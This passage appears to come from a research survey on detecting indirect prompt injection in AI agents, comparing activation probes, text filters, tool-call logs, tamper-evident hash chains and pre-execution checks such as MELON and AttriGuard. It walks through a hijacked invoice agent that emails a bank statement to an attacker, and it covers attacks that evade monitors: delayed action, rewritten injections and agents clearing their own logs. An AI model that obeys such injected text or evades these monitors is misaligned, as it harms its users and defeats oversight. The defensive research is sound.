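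Setting the threshold on the new application's own ordinary traffic did not help the new probe, which caught 74% of successful attacks, compared with 87% for the standard probe. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of normal outputs lies above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides most of the shortcut. A team that can set such a threshold may therefore gain little from matched negatives in a new application.

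Many of the misses were attacks that the agent resisted. On Qwen3.5-9B, with a threshold set on the new application's traffic, the agent obeyed 8% of the attacks that the new probe missed and 49% of those it caught. The difference was large and in this direction for four of the six models. There was no difference on Gemma-4-31B.

### A text filter trained on the same data

Kale and Vishwanath also compare a probe with a text filter trained on the same examples, which the tests of TaskTracker did not do. Their filter is deliberately simple. It counts the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, gives more weight to rare ones, and applies logistic regression. It uses no language model, and its input excludes the user request and the conversation history.

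The table gives medians for the probe and the filter, both trained with matched negatives.

| | Familiar applications: probe | Familiar: text filter | New applications: probe | New: text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, formatted attack against twin | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, plain-text attack against twin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Look-alikes flagged at 0.5 | 11% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
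| Plain-text attacks flagged at 0.5 | 96% | 85% | 58% | 0% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the training applications | 95% | 100% | 82% | 38% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the test application | 94% | 96% | 74% | 87% |

A filter that counts words detects formatted attacks at least as well as a probe that reads activations. The test attacks use the same formatted block as many of the training attacks, and the block's wording is easy to recognise. Plain-text attacks better test whether a detector responds to the request itself, and on these the probe leads by 0.03 in familiar applications and 0.07 in new ones. The probe's threshold also transfers better. With a threshold set on the training applications, the filter caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications, although it ranked formatted attacks almost perfectly.

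These are practical advantages, but they don't show that activations contain information that the text lacks. The model had processed the user's request and the whole conversation before the probe read its activation, whereas the filter received only one tool output. A stronger text classifier given the full conversation might match the probe, but Kale and Vishwanath did not train one. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B detected exposure from the text of other models' runs, which also suggests that the text may be enough.

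Probes have larger leads over ready-made filters. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a set with difficult harmless examples, compared with 0.709 for ProtectAI's text filter. But the filter was trained on different data, so some or all of the probe's lead may come from more suitable training examples rather than from its use of activations. Such examples can make a large difference. In familiar applications, training Kale and Vishwanath's own filter with matched negatives cut its alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%.

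*When Benchmarks Lie* compares two ways of detecting attacks with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its author, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, asked the model whether a text was an attack, and separately trained a probe on the model's activations. At a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, the model's answers caught 46% of indirect injections and the probe caught 68%. A probe can thus extract more from a model than a simple question does, although only the probe had labelled examples to learn from.

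### Larger and more varied training sets

Dong and colleagues address the criticism from Li and colleagues in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They point out that the criticism came from a study of only 80 runs, and that the gap between their own probe's training and held-out scores narrowed as the training set grew. The probe's score of 0.965 on InjecAgent and AgentDyn also counts in its favour.

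This answers one version of the criticism well. A probe that had learned the vocabulary of Slack messages would do much worse on bank bills than on Slack messages. More data and more varied data make a probe less likely to learn vocabulary specific to one source.

Position and length cues, however, are present in both the training and the held-out applications of AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers reached 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications, so a shortcut can transfer nearly as well as a probe, and we would expect it to produce a narrow gap. The score on InjecAgent and AgentDyn is stronger evidence because those benchmarks have other tasks and tools, but an injection usually lengthens a tool output there too. Testing on clean twins from those benchmarks would show how much of the 0.965 depends on the injection.

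The criticism is also relevant to Dong and colleagues' defence, which adds a passage of reasoning when the probe's score exceeds 0.5. At that threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's version of the standard probe flagged 16–35% of ordinary tool outputs in runs without an attack, depending on the model and application. If the original probes behave similarly, the defence adds reasoning to many harmless tasks. Task completion fell only slightly, which suggests that the extra reasoning usually does little damage in these cases.

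### Leaving out a whole dataset

Kale and Vishwanath tested transfer only within AgentDojo, while Dong and colleagues also used two other agent benchmarks. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 examples of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text, with 47% of the examples malicious. In the usual test, every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the probe is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one, and the procedure is repeated for each dataset.

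On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the usual test overstated AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165. Results on individual datasets were even less predictable. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without training on any of them, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Two of the datasets resemble the invoice agent's situation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 71% of the attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. It also wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary emails from the Enron archive.

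Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier could predict the source from the activations 89% of the time. This shortcut doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appears on datasets that contain both kinds of example. Removing 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap.

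Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. One of them removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source. This raised detection by 21 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, which suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about attacks.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem in probes for harmful requests. Those probes detect a user asking for something dangerous, whereas an injection can ask for something as ordinary as forwarding a file. The probes' accuracy exceeded 98% on familiar data and fell by 15 to 99 points on new data. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well, and controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction. The size of the drop may not carry over to injection probes,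 but the comparison with word-sequence counts agrees with Kale and Vishwanath's result on formatted attacks.

### Typing errors and where the probe reads

Typing errors can also change activations. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a typing error rotates the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stays about the same. About 10 tokens later, the rotation is below 15% of its original size.

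The rotation limits how far a linear probe's score can move. If the activation has length $R$ and rotates by an angle $\theta$, the score $z$ changes by at most

$$|\Delta z| \le 2R\,\lVert w \rVert \sin(\theta/2),$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. A typing error 10 tokens before the reading position rotated the activation there by 4.7°, which limits the change to $0.08\,R\lVert w \rVert$. Replacing a final question mark with a slash, one token before the reading position, rotated it by 26.4° and raised the limit to $0.46\,R\lVert w \rVert$. Errors near the end of a message are therefore the most dangerous to a probe that reads the last token.

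David and colleagues tested such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, making an average of 3.3 character changes per message. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it can change very little even when detection at a strict threshold drops substantially.

They tried three repairs:

- Training on messages with typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7.
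- Probes that combine activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. With an error in every second word, however, the two best of these lost almost 4 points, and one that averaged across the message lost 17.
- Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The software does this on a temporary branch of the model's computation and then discards it, so the answer to the user doesn't change.

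The probe tests used one model, and they used user messages rather than tool outputs. An agent probe that reads at the marker before the reply is already reading a few tokens past the end of the tool output, so it may lose less.

Unfamiliar data hurt detection far more than typing errors did. On seven datasets containing both attacks and harmless text, the same kind of probe caught only 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when the dataset was new to it, even with the threshold reset for each dataset. The fixed text raised this to 47.2%.

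David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, then tested what the added text should contain, using three models and 13 datasets and always leaving the dataset under test out of training. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. An instruction to classify it as A or B, with no meaning attached to the letters, did about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An unrelated fact about the ocean had almost no effect on Llama. Asking for a classification seems to arrange the activations in a way that transfers better, even when the instruction doesn't mention attacks. But a gain of up to 4 points closes only part of the gap of 8 to 16 points.

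### Probes trained only on harmless runs

A team could train a probe to recognise wrong tool calls using ordinary runs, where agents also make mistakes, and hope that it flags the calls an attacker causes. This would not require examples of injections. The idea has some support in ordinary conditions. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect incorrect calls in a function-calling benchmark. For most models the AUROC exceeded 0.80 at most layers, and the probes largely transferred to kinds of error absent from training.

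In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether probes trained on harmless runs still detect wrong tool calls under attack. They ran three models on AgentDojo and counted a step as wrong if its calls did not match the benchmark's reference. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 in harmless runs and 0.702 under prompt injection. Under a separate attack called system override, it fell to 0.431, which means correct calls tended to receive higher error scores than wrong ones.

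This probe was weak even without prompt injection, and injection did not make it worse. Part of the difference from Yeats and colleagues' results may come from when the activation was read. Yeats and colleagues read it at the end of the finished call, while Bhandari and Lingthep read it before the model had written the call. The tasks also differ, since AgentDojo's require several steps.

A simpler signal that needs no training did better than the probe on all three models. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities were over possible next tokens while it wrote the call. On Qwen2.5-14B it scored 0.763 under prompt injection and 0.758 under system override. Most of these differences could be chance, since only six of 72 comparisons between the probe and simpler scores were statistically significant, all on Qwen2.5-14B under system override.

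### Attackers who know about the probe

Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker who knows a probe is in use can optimise inputs so that the probe classifies the model's activations as harmless. Dong and colleagues' probes kept AUROCs above 0.99 in one adaptive test. In another, they scored 1.000 on Qwen3-8B and 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B.

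## What a tool-call log records and how a hijacked run is reconstructed from it

A tool-call log requires no access to the model's activations, because the software that runs the tools can record every call. After the third email, a probe can at best predict whether the invoice agent will send the bank statement, whereas the log of the finished run shows whether it did.

### The invoice run as a log

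At the start of a run, a useful log records the user's request, the user's identity, the versions of the agent and the model, and the account whose permissions the tools use. For each call, it records the time, the tool, the arguments, the source of each argument, and the output. The log of the hijacked invoice agent's run might look like this:

| Step | Time | Tool and arguments | Output | Source of the arguments |
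|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Search email: "invoice" | Three emails | User's request |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Open email 1 | Invoice, 120 euros | Step 1 |
| 3 | 09:14:08 | Open email 2 | Invoice, 75 euros | Step 1 |
| 4 | 09:14:11 | Open email 3 | Invoice, 410 euros, and an instruction to forward the latest bank statement | Step 1 |
| 5 | 09:14:15 | Find file: latest bank statement | September statement | Step 4 |
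| 6 | 09:14:19 | Send email: outside address, September statement | Sent | Address from step 4, file from step 5 |

The log should also include the final answer, a correct list of three amounts. The last column links steps 5 and 6 to the third email, so an investigator can see that a stranger's text supplied the address. Without that column, the two steps would look like an ordinary file search and email.

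A model writes tool-call arguments without stating their source, so the software has to infer it. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the words in each outgoing argument with all earlier tool outputs and the agent's memory. An earlier text counted as a source if it shared at least three words of four or more characters with the argument, or covered at least 20% of it. In 22 hijacked runs, the method traced the injection correctly every time and made no false attributions. However, the injections were undisguised, and an agent that paraphrases its sources would leave fewer matching words.

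Knowing where a call's arguments came from is not enough to tell whether the call was proper. In one of these hijacked runs, the agent sent a report to the user's supervisor, as asked, and another to the attacker. The arguments of both calls came from the same memory record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, distinguishes what influences an action from what justifies it. The third email influenced step 6, but only the user's request could have justified that step.

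### Where to record, and how to notice altered entries

The agent's own software can record the most, including the request and the model's reasoning, but a hijacked agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to delete the record. A gateway, a separate program that passes messages between an agent and its tools, is harder for the agent to reach. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector on gateway logs, which contain the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls but not the prompts or the reasoning. The services behind the tools can also keep logs. A bank's record of a statement download would survive the loss of the agent's log but would not contain the email that led to the download.

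Many teams already record their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Its basic record, a span, has a name, start and end times, an identifier and the identifier of the span that started it, so the spans for one run form a tree. The conventions for AI agents, which were still under development in late 2025, added the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Arguments and outputs were optional because they can contain sensitive data. Without them, a team would know that the invoice agent sent an email, but not what it sent or to whom. The tree also shows which operation started another, but not which text supplied an argument, so a team has to add its own field for that.

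A chain of hashes can reveal later changes to a log. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. The software computes the fingerprint $h_i$ of each entry $e_i$ from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means joining the two texts. If someone edits entry 4 to remove the instruction from the third email, the recomputed $h_4$ no longer matches the stored one, and neither do $h_5$ and $h_6$, which depend on it. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every fingerprint from entry 4 onwards, and deleting entries 5 and 6 leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The logging software should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter. Even then,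 the chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so it can't show that an entry was accurate or that the software recorded every call.

Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident logs in the works they surveyed. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for tracing attacks through logs, assumes that the attacker can't modify the log. In the paper's own example, an injection on a web page makes an agent register the attacker's access key on a code-hosting site and later clear its own working memory. If the agent could also clear the log, the investigator would have no record of the key.

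### Attacks that a log misses

Some injections change only the final answer, as in the Slack leak. A log that includes the answer would at least contain the attacker's link, but a detector that examines only tool calls would miss the injection. Yao and colleagues exclude attacks that don't lead to a tool call.

An agent can also act outside its logged tools. If it runs a script, the log may contain only the call that started the script, while the script changes files and contacts outside servers. The operating system can record these actions separately, but an investigator would then have to link those records to the original call.

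Truncated outputs are a simpler problem. If the logging software keeps only the first 500 characters of each output, the log will include the invoice at the top of the third email but may omit the instruction below it. Step 6 would then still look suspicious, but an investigator couldn't tell from the log what caused it.

The injection can also come from an earlier run. An agent may save an injected instruction to its memory on Monday and obey it on Thursday, and Thursday's log would contain the memory record but not the original source. Yao and colleagues tried linking such sessions through the stored item. They found the entry point of the injection in more than 85% of 45 cases, but consider the sample too small to generalize from.

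### Giving the whole log to a language model

With a complete log, the simplest detector is a strong language model that reads the whole run and judges whether it was safe. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 synthetic runs, 497 of them unsafe. Indirect injection is only one of eight sources of risk in the set, along with malicious users, harmful tools and the agent's own mistakes. A run in which the agent resisted an injection counts as safe.

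They report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged runs that are unsafe) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5.4 had the best F1, at 76.7%, with a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 87.1%. Given the mix of safe and unsafe runs in the set, this implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of 75.0%, and AgentDoG, a small model trained to judge agent runs, reached 71.1%. An investigator needs to know the source of the risk to remove the injected text, but GPT-5.4 identified it in only 33.6% of unsafe runs. The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

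### A label for every step

A single verdict on the whole invoice run would not show which email to delete or which actions to reverse. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) introduces a dataset with a label for every step. It contains 12,536 runs, with 71,024 steps in total, across email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Each label marks a step as benign (B), hijacked (H), the point where the agent reads an injection it goes on to obey (I), or the point where the agent reads an injection and resists it (F).

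| Kind of run | Number | Example of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4,000 | B B B B |
| Harmless, with content that resembles an attack | 1,500 | B B B B |
| Resisted injection | 1,500 | B B F B |
| Successful attack | 5,536 | Full hijack: B B I H H; partial: B B I H B; delayed: B B I B H B |

The invoice run would be labeled B B B I H H, a full hijack, because every call after the third email serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent follows the injection for one or two steps and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues the user's task for at least one step before it acts on the injection.

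The same two researchers then trained a detector on these labels, which they describe in *DriftNet* (2026). It processes a finished run as follows:

1. The software writes each step as one line of text that contains the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the output. An existing sentence encoder, which the researchers leave unchanged, turns the line into 768 numbers.
2. The software compares the arguments with a list of the user's contacts and adds four numbers. Three describe email addresses in the arguments, especially addresses outside the list, and the fourth shows whether the arguments contain an outside web address.
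3. A small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, processes all the steps together. Attention runs in both directions, so the vector for step 4 can reflect what the agent did at step 6.
4. One output gives the probability that an attacker hijacked the run, and another gives a label for every step.

If $h_t$ is the final vector for step $t$ of $T$, the outputs are

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(f\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right)\right), \qquad q_t = \text{softmax}(g(h_t)),$$

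where $f$ and $g$ are small networks and softmax turns four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The trained part has about 1.8 million parameters, so it is tiny next to a language model. Resisted injections make up only 2.1% of steps, so an error on one counts about 35 times as much in training as an error on a benign step.

In one banking run from the dataset, a fee lookup returns a demand to send sensitive information to an outside "security audit" address. The four numbers for that step are (0, 0, 0, 0) because the agent's tool-call arguments are still harmless. At the next step, the agent adds the address as a payment recipient, and the numbers become (1, 1, 0.33, 0).

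### How well DriftNet works

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet once on 1,722 runs whose task templates did not occur in training. For comparison, they trained a surface baseline on the same runs. The baseline is a logistic regression on six simple values, including the counts of steps, outside recipients and matches with a list of 26 suspicious keywords.

| Share of runs flagged | Surface baseline | DriftNet |
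|---|---|---|
| Full hijacks (450) | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijacks (208) | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijacks (117) | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted injections (218) | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless look-alikes (204) | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Other harmless runs (525) | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet's overall F1 was 0.983, compared with 0.678 for the baseline. It also identified the step where the injection entered in 98.7% of attacked runs. Its gain over the baseline was largest on partial and delayed hijacks, where one or two hostile calls are mixed with ordinary ones and simple counts barely change.

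The zero for resisted injections is also notable because detectors of exposure flag these cases by design. DriftNet has an easier task than a probe that predicts obedience because its input includes the steps after the injection. The agent's stated reasoning probably helps too, since a text encoder can directly detect a statement that the agent will ignore a suspicious request. A gateway log lacks this reasoning, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain do not report a test without it.

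The data limit what we can conclude from these scores. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated every run, following separate instructions for harmless and attacked runs, so a detector could learn how that model writes an attack. The generated users, companies and contacts also help predict a run's outcome. A lookup table that identifies a run's simulated world and predicts that world's most common outcome in the training data is right 86.1% of the time on the dataset's standard test. On the split that DriftNet uses, it is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common outcome.

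DriftNet's four added numbers do not identify the world, but the text of each step includes names and addresses that can. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that recognizing the world can't explain how DriftNet finds the exact step, because the world is the same throughout a run. That is a good argument for the step labels, but the overall F1 is less certain until they test on worlds absent from training.

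The results may not carry over to other agents either. Wang and Zhang trained a different classifier on 21 features of agent runs, including how far each step's wording was from the task description. Its AUROC was 0.853 when all the attack scenarios appeared in training, but between 0.39 and 0.57 on a scenario left out of training. DriftNet was tested on new tasks, but they came from the same five domains and the same generating model as its training data. The runs are also short, with 3 to 11 steps, and none of the attacks is designed to evade the detector.

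DriftNet's 12 misses suggest how an attacker might evade detection. In 11 of them, the hostile actions, such as freezing a bank card or moving an email, stayed inside the user's own systems, so the check for outside recipients found nothing. In nine, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, which is partly a fault in the data. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a probability below 0.12, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

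### Working backwards from a bad call

AgentTracer, by Yao and colleagues, looks for the cause of a harmful call that someone has already noticed, such as the email with the bank statement. It first cuts the log down to the part between the user's request and that call. A language model then reads the agent's reasoning before each call and identifies which item led to the decision. From these results, the software builds a graph in which the items are nodes and each call is an arrow from the item that prompted it to the item it produced.

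For the invoice agent, arrows lead from the request to the three emails, from the third email to the bank statement, and from the statement to the sent message. AgentTracer next works out what the request permits by combining it with general rules about operations, for example that summarising a file also requires finding and reading it. It then checks whether each call's action and target are permitted and whether the call meets conditions such as an amount or a required confirmation.

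The calls that find the file and send it both fail the check, because listing amounts requires neither. AgentTracer traces these calls back from the sent message to the third email. That email came from outside, so AgentTracer reports an injection that entered at step 4. If the trail ended at the user's request, AgentTracer would attribute the calls to the agent's own mistake.

The accountant's email requires an extra rule because the user wants the agent to take instructions from a message. AgentTracer lets an item supply only what the user's request allows. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may provide the payee and the amount, but no new tasks. If the user asks it to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may provide the steps. A document that the manual mentions may provide data, but not steps.

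Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 successful attacks from AgentDyn and 300 from InjecAgent, mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls from five months of use. It found the exact entry point in 93.3% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. It recovered about 90% of the attackers' calls, and about 94% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack. The test is easier than the volume of ordinary traffic suggests, because narrowing the log to one request removes most of that traffic.

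In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found 94% of entry points. The best of seven alternatives, AgentArmor, found 76%, and the coding agent Codex found 70% by reading the raw log. AgentArmor recovered slightly more of the attackers' calls, but only 54% of the calls it reported were hostile, compared with 93% for AgentTracer. The researchers had to rebuild some of the alternatives from their published descriptions.

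The method relies heavily on the agent's recorded reasoning. Linking calls only by their order in time reduced accuracy on the entry point from 91% to 74%, and the share of hostile calls recovered from 90% to 59%. A gateway log would also limit the method to linking calls by time. Even when reasoning is recorded, it may differ from what actually led to the call.

A strange call is weak evidence of an attack, because agents also depart from the user's request when no injection is present. In a test on 100 harmless runs, AgentTracer correctly marked 25 of 394 actions as such departures and wrongly marked 13 of the remaining 369, or 3.5%.

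### Learning from harmless logs

In TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues learn rules from logs of normal runs and flag runs that break them, so they need neither labelled attacks nor a known bad call. One of their test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then calls the tools of one or more departments.

TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels according to this order. The departments share a level because the agent may call them in any order. TraceAegis then splits each run into short sequences, such as keyword lookup, analysis, orthopaedics. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurred, for example that patients sent to orthopaedics had knee or arm pain. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or a familiar one whose conditions don't fit, as when the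 agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The researchers built two test agents, one for the clinic and one for company purchases, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. TraceAegis's best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchases, although the paper's introduction gives the higher score for purchases. DeepSeek-V3, the language model behind the best clinic result, had an F1 of 0.850 when it classified the runs without the learned rules. In a technology company's internal attack exercise, TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the sequence of calls. That figure doesn't show how often it would flag the company's normal runs.

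All these agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. The invoice agent's user might ask for an unusual but legitimate combination of tools, and TraceAegis would flag it as unfamiliar. AgentDyn's tasks, which involve changes of plan, would be a hard test for this approach. TraceAegis could also miss an attack. If the user often has the agent forward bank statements to an accountant, steps 5 and 6 form a familiar sequence, and only a rule about the recipient could catch the theft.

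### Following a marker string through a run

When a team tests its own agents, it can plant something in the injection that is easy to find in the log. Wang and Zhang gave each injected instruction a unique marker string, the word "SECRET" followed by eight random characters, and searched every tool call and output for it. They used systems in which one agent reads a document and writes a summary to shared memory, and another agent reads the summary and sends a report. The marker can reach four stages:

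- exposed: the marker appears in a tool output;
- persisted: the first agent writes it to memory;
- relayed: the second agent reads it from memory;
- executed: it appears in the arguments of an outgoing call.

The attack success rate measures only the last stage. A rate of zero could mean that the first agent left the injection out of its summary, or that the second agent read it but did not follow it. In 40 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the marker never reached memory. With GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek's chat model in both roles, the marker reached all four stages every time.

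This difference matters when a team combines models. When another model wrote the summary and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the second agent, two of three runs ended with the marker in an outgoing call. Three runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a success rate of zero with Claude in both roles would have given false confidence about Claude as the second agent.

The marker also shows how many steps pass before a hijacked agent acts on the injection. Hijacked GPT-4o-mini agents typically acted on it in their next step. Some DeepSeek agents finished the user's whole task first and acted up to 12 steps later. A monitor that checks only a few steps after suspicious text would miss those attacks, and so would a log that discards old entries during a run.

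A marker tracks only its own string, not the instruction around it. If a summary dropped the string but kept the request to forward the bank statement, someone reading the log would wrongly conclude that the first agent had removed the injection. The marker also seems able to survive when the instruction has been weakened. In three runs, GPT-4o-mini summarized a PDF for another GPT-4o-mini agent. The marker reached the second agent every time, but that agent never acted on the instruction. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini acted on the instruction in all three runs. Wang and Zhang suspect that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something weaker.

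## Checking a tool call before it runs

The log of the invoice run shows the theft only after the email tool has sent the bank statement. The software that runs the tools can also check each call before running it. It then has more information than a text filter, because the call specifies the recipient and the attachment.

One way to check a tool call is to find out what caused it. The invoice agent opens emails because its user wants a list of amounts, but it sends the bank statement because of a sentence in the third email. Software can test for the cause by changing part of the agent's input and checking whether the call changes. MELON removes the user's request, AttriGuard weakens the outside text, and ActGuard removes one passage at a time.

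### Removing the user's request

If an injection caused a tool call, the agent should still make that call when the user's request is removed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect injections. At each step, the software runs the agent's model a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. This masked run receives all the tool outputs so far as one text, and the software stores the proposed calls without executing them.

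The software then describes each call in words and converts the description to a vector $\phi$. It raises an alarm if a call $c$ from the real run is close enough to any stored call $h$:

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{\lVert\phi(c)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(h)\rVert} > 0.8$$

For emails, MELON compares the recipients and ignores the message text. In the invoice run, both versions of the agent would look up the bank statement after reading the third email, and MELON would stop the run. If the agent resisted the injection, the hostile call would appear only in the masked run, so MELON would not raise an alarm. MELON is therefore meant to detect when an injection has hijacked the agent, whereas TaskTracker detects when the agent has been exposed to one.

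Storing the masked calls matters because the attacker's call may appear earlier in the masked run, which has no other task to finish. In the original run, a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it follows the attacker's instructions.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%. Task completion fell from 80.4% to 68.0% without an attack. Under the most effective attack format, it fell from 54.1% to 32.9%, because an alarm ends the whole run.

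MELON also flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because nobody had verified the instructions. But a user who wants the agent to follow instructions emailed by their accountant would get the same alarm, and MELON cannot distinguish that email from an attacker's.

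In 73% of 66 attacks that evaded detection on three models, the attacker's goal needed only a text answer, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive.

The paper's title calls the defence provable, which refers to a version with $n$ different neutral requests. If a harmless call has an average similarity of $\mu$ to the masked calls, and the threshold $\theta$ is higher, the chance of a false alarm is at most

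$$e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.3$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the bound is about 0.0003 (the paper prints 0.00018). It holds only if the masked runs err independently, but wording that defeats one neutral request may well defeat the others. Setting $n = 100$ would also add 100 model runs to every step. The reported experiments use one neutral request at a time.

### Weakening the outside text

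He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's request and change what the agent has read. They define the control effect of outside text on a call $c$ as

$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c).$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of the call given the original tool outputs, and $p_0(c)$ is its probability given outputs that supply the same facts but no longer steer the agent. Suppose the invoice agent sends the statement with probability 0.60 after the original email and 0.01 after a weakened version. The control effect is then log 60, or 4.1. If the agent opens the next email with probability 0.90 after the original and 0.88 after the weakened version, the control effect for that call is 0.02.

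Many closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model again and checks whether the call reappears:

1. A language model rewrites each new tool output. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reported statements, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons for an action.
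2. The agent's model receives the user's request, the rewritten outputs and its own earlier calls, and proposes its next calls. The earlier calls stay unchanged, which prevents small differences in planning from building up.
3. The software blocks the original call if no call to the same tool appears in the new proposal, and runs it if the arguments match too. If only the tool matches, a judge model compares the two versions with the user's request and decides.
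4. A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning, and the agent continues.

The real agent keeps working from the original text. When He and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini act on the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of tasks without an attack, compared with 70.6% for the full method.

In tests on 882 AgentDojo attack cases, none of four standard attack formats succeeded against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B. When there was no attack, AttriGuard raised task completion from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.3% on Llama. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 points on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls. AttriGuard tests each call separately, so a long task has more chances for a harmless mismatch. Weaker rewriting also let some attacks through. With only the first operation, which flattens structured data, 12.2% of attacks succeeded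 on GPT-4.1-mini.

He and colleagues also tested MELON. With this defense, the average attack success rate was 0.3% on Gemini but 10.5% on Llama, compared with 15.5% for an undefended Llama agent. MELON's developers had reported 1.3% on the same Llama model, using a partly different set of attack formats.

The defences differed more against attacks that adapted to them. For each of 61 cases, a search program rewrote the injection up to 200 times, using a description of the defence and feedback on which calls it had blocked. On Gemini, the attack success rate rose from zero to 82% against MELON and from zero to 6.6% (four cases) against AttriGuard. On Llama, the rate against AttriGuard was 9.8%. The same team built AttriGuard and adapted the attack program, so these figures need an independent check.

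All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The search had reduced the injected instruction to a hint that more information was available there. That hint contains no command for AttriGuard to weaken, and visiting a page can be a reasonable step in the user's task.

### Predicting the next tool

AttriGuard accepts or blocks a call without finding the passage that caused it. Wang and colleagues designed ActGuard to find and remove that passage, so that the agent can continue with the rest of what it has read.

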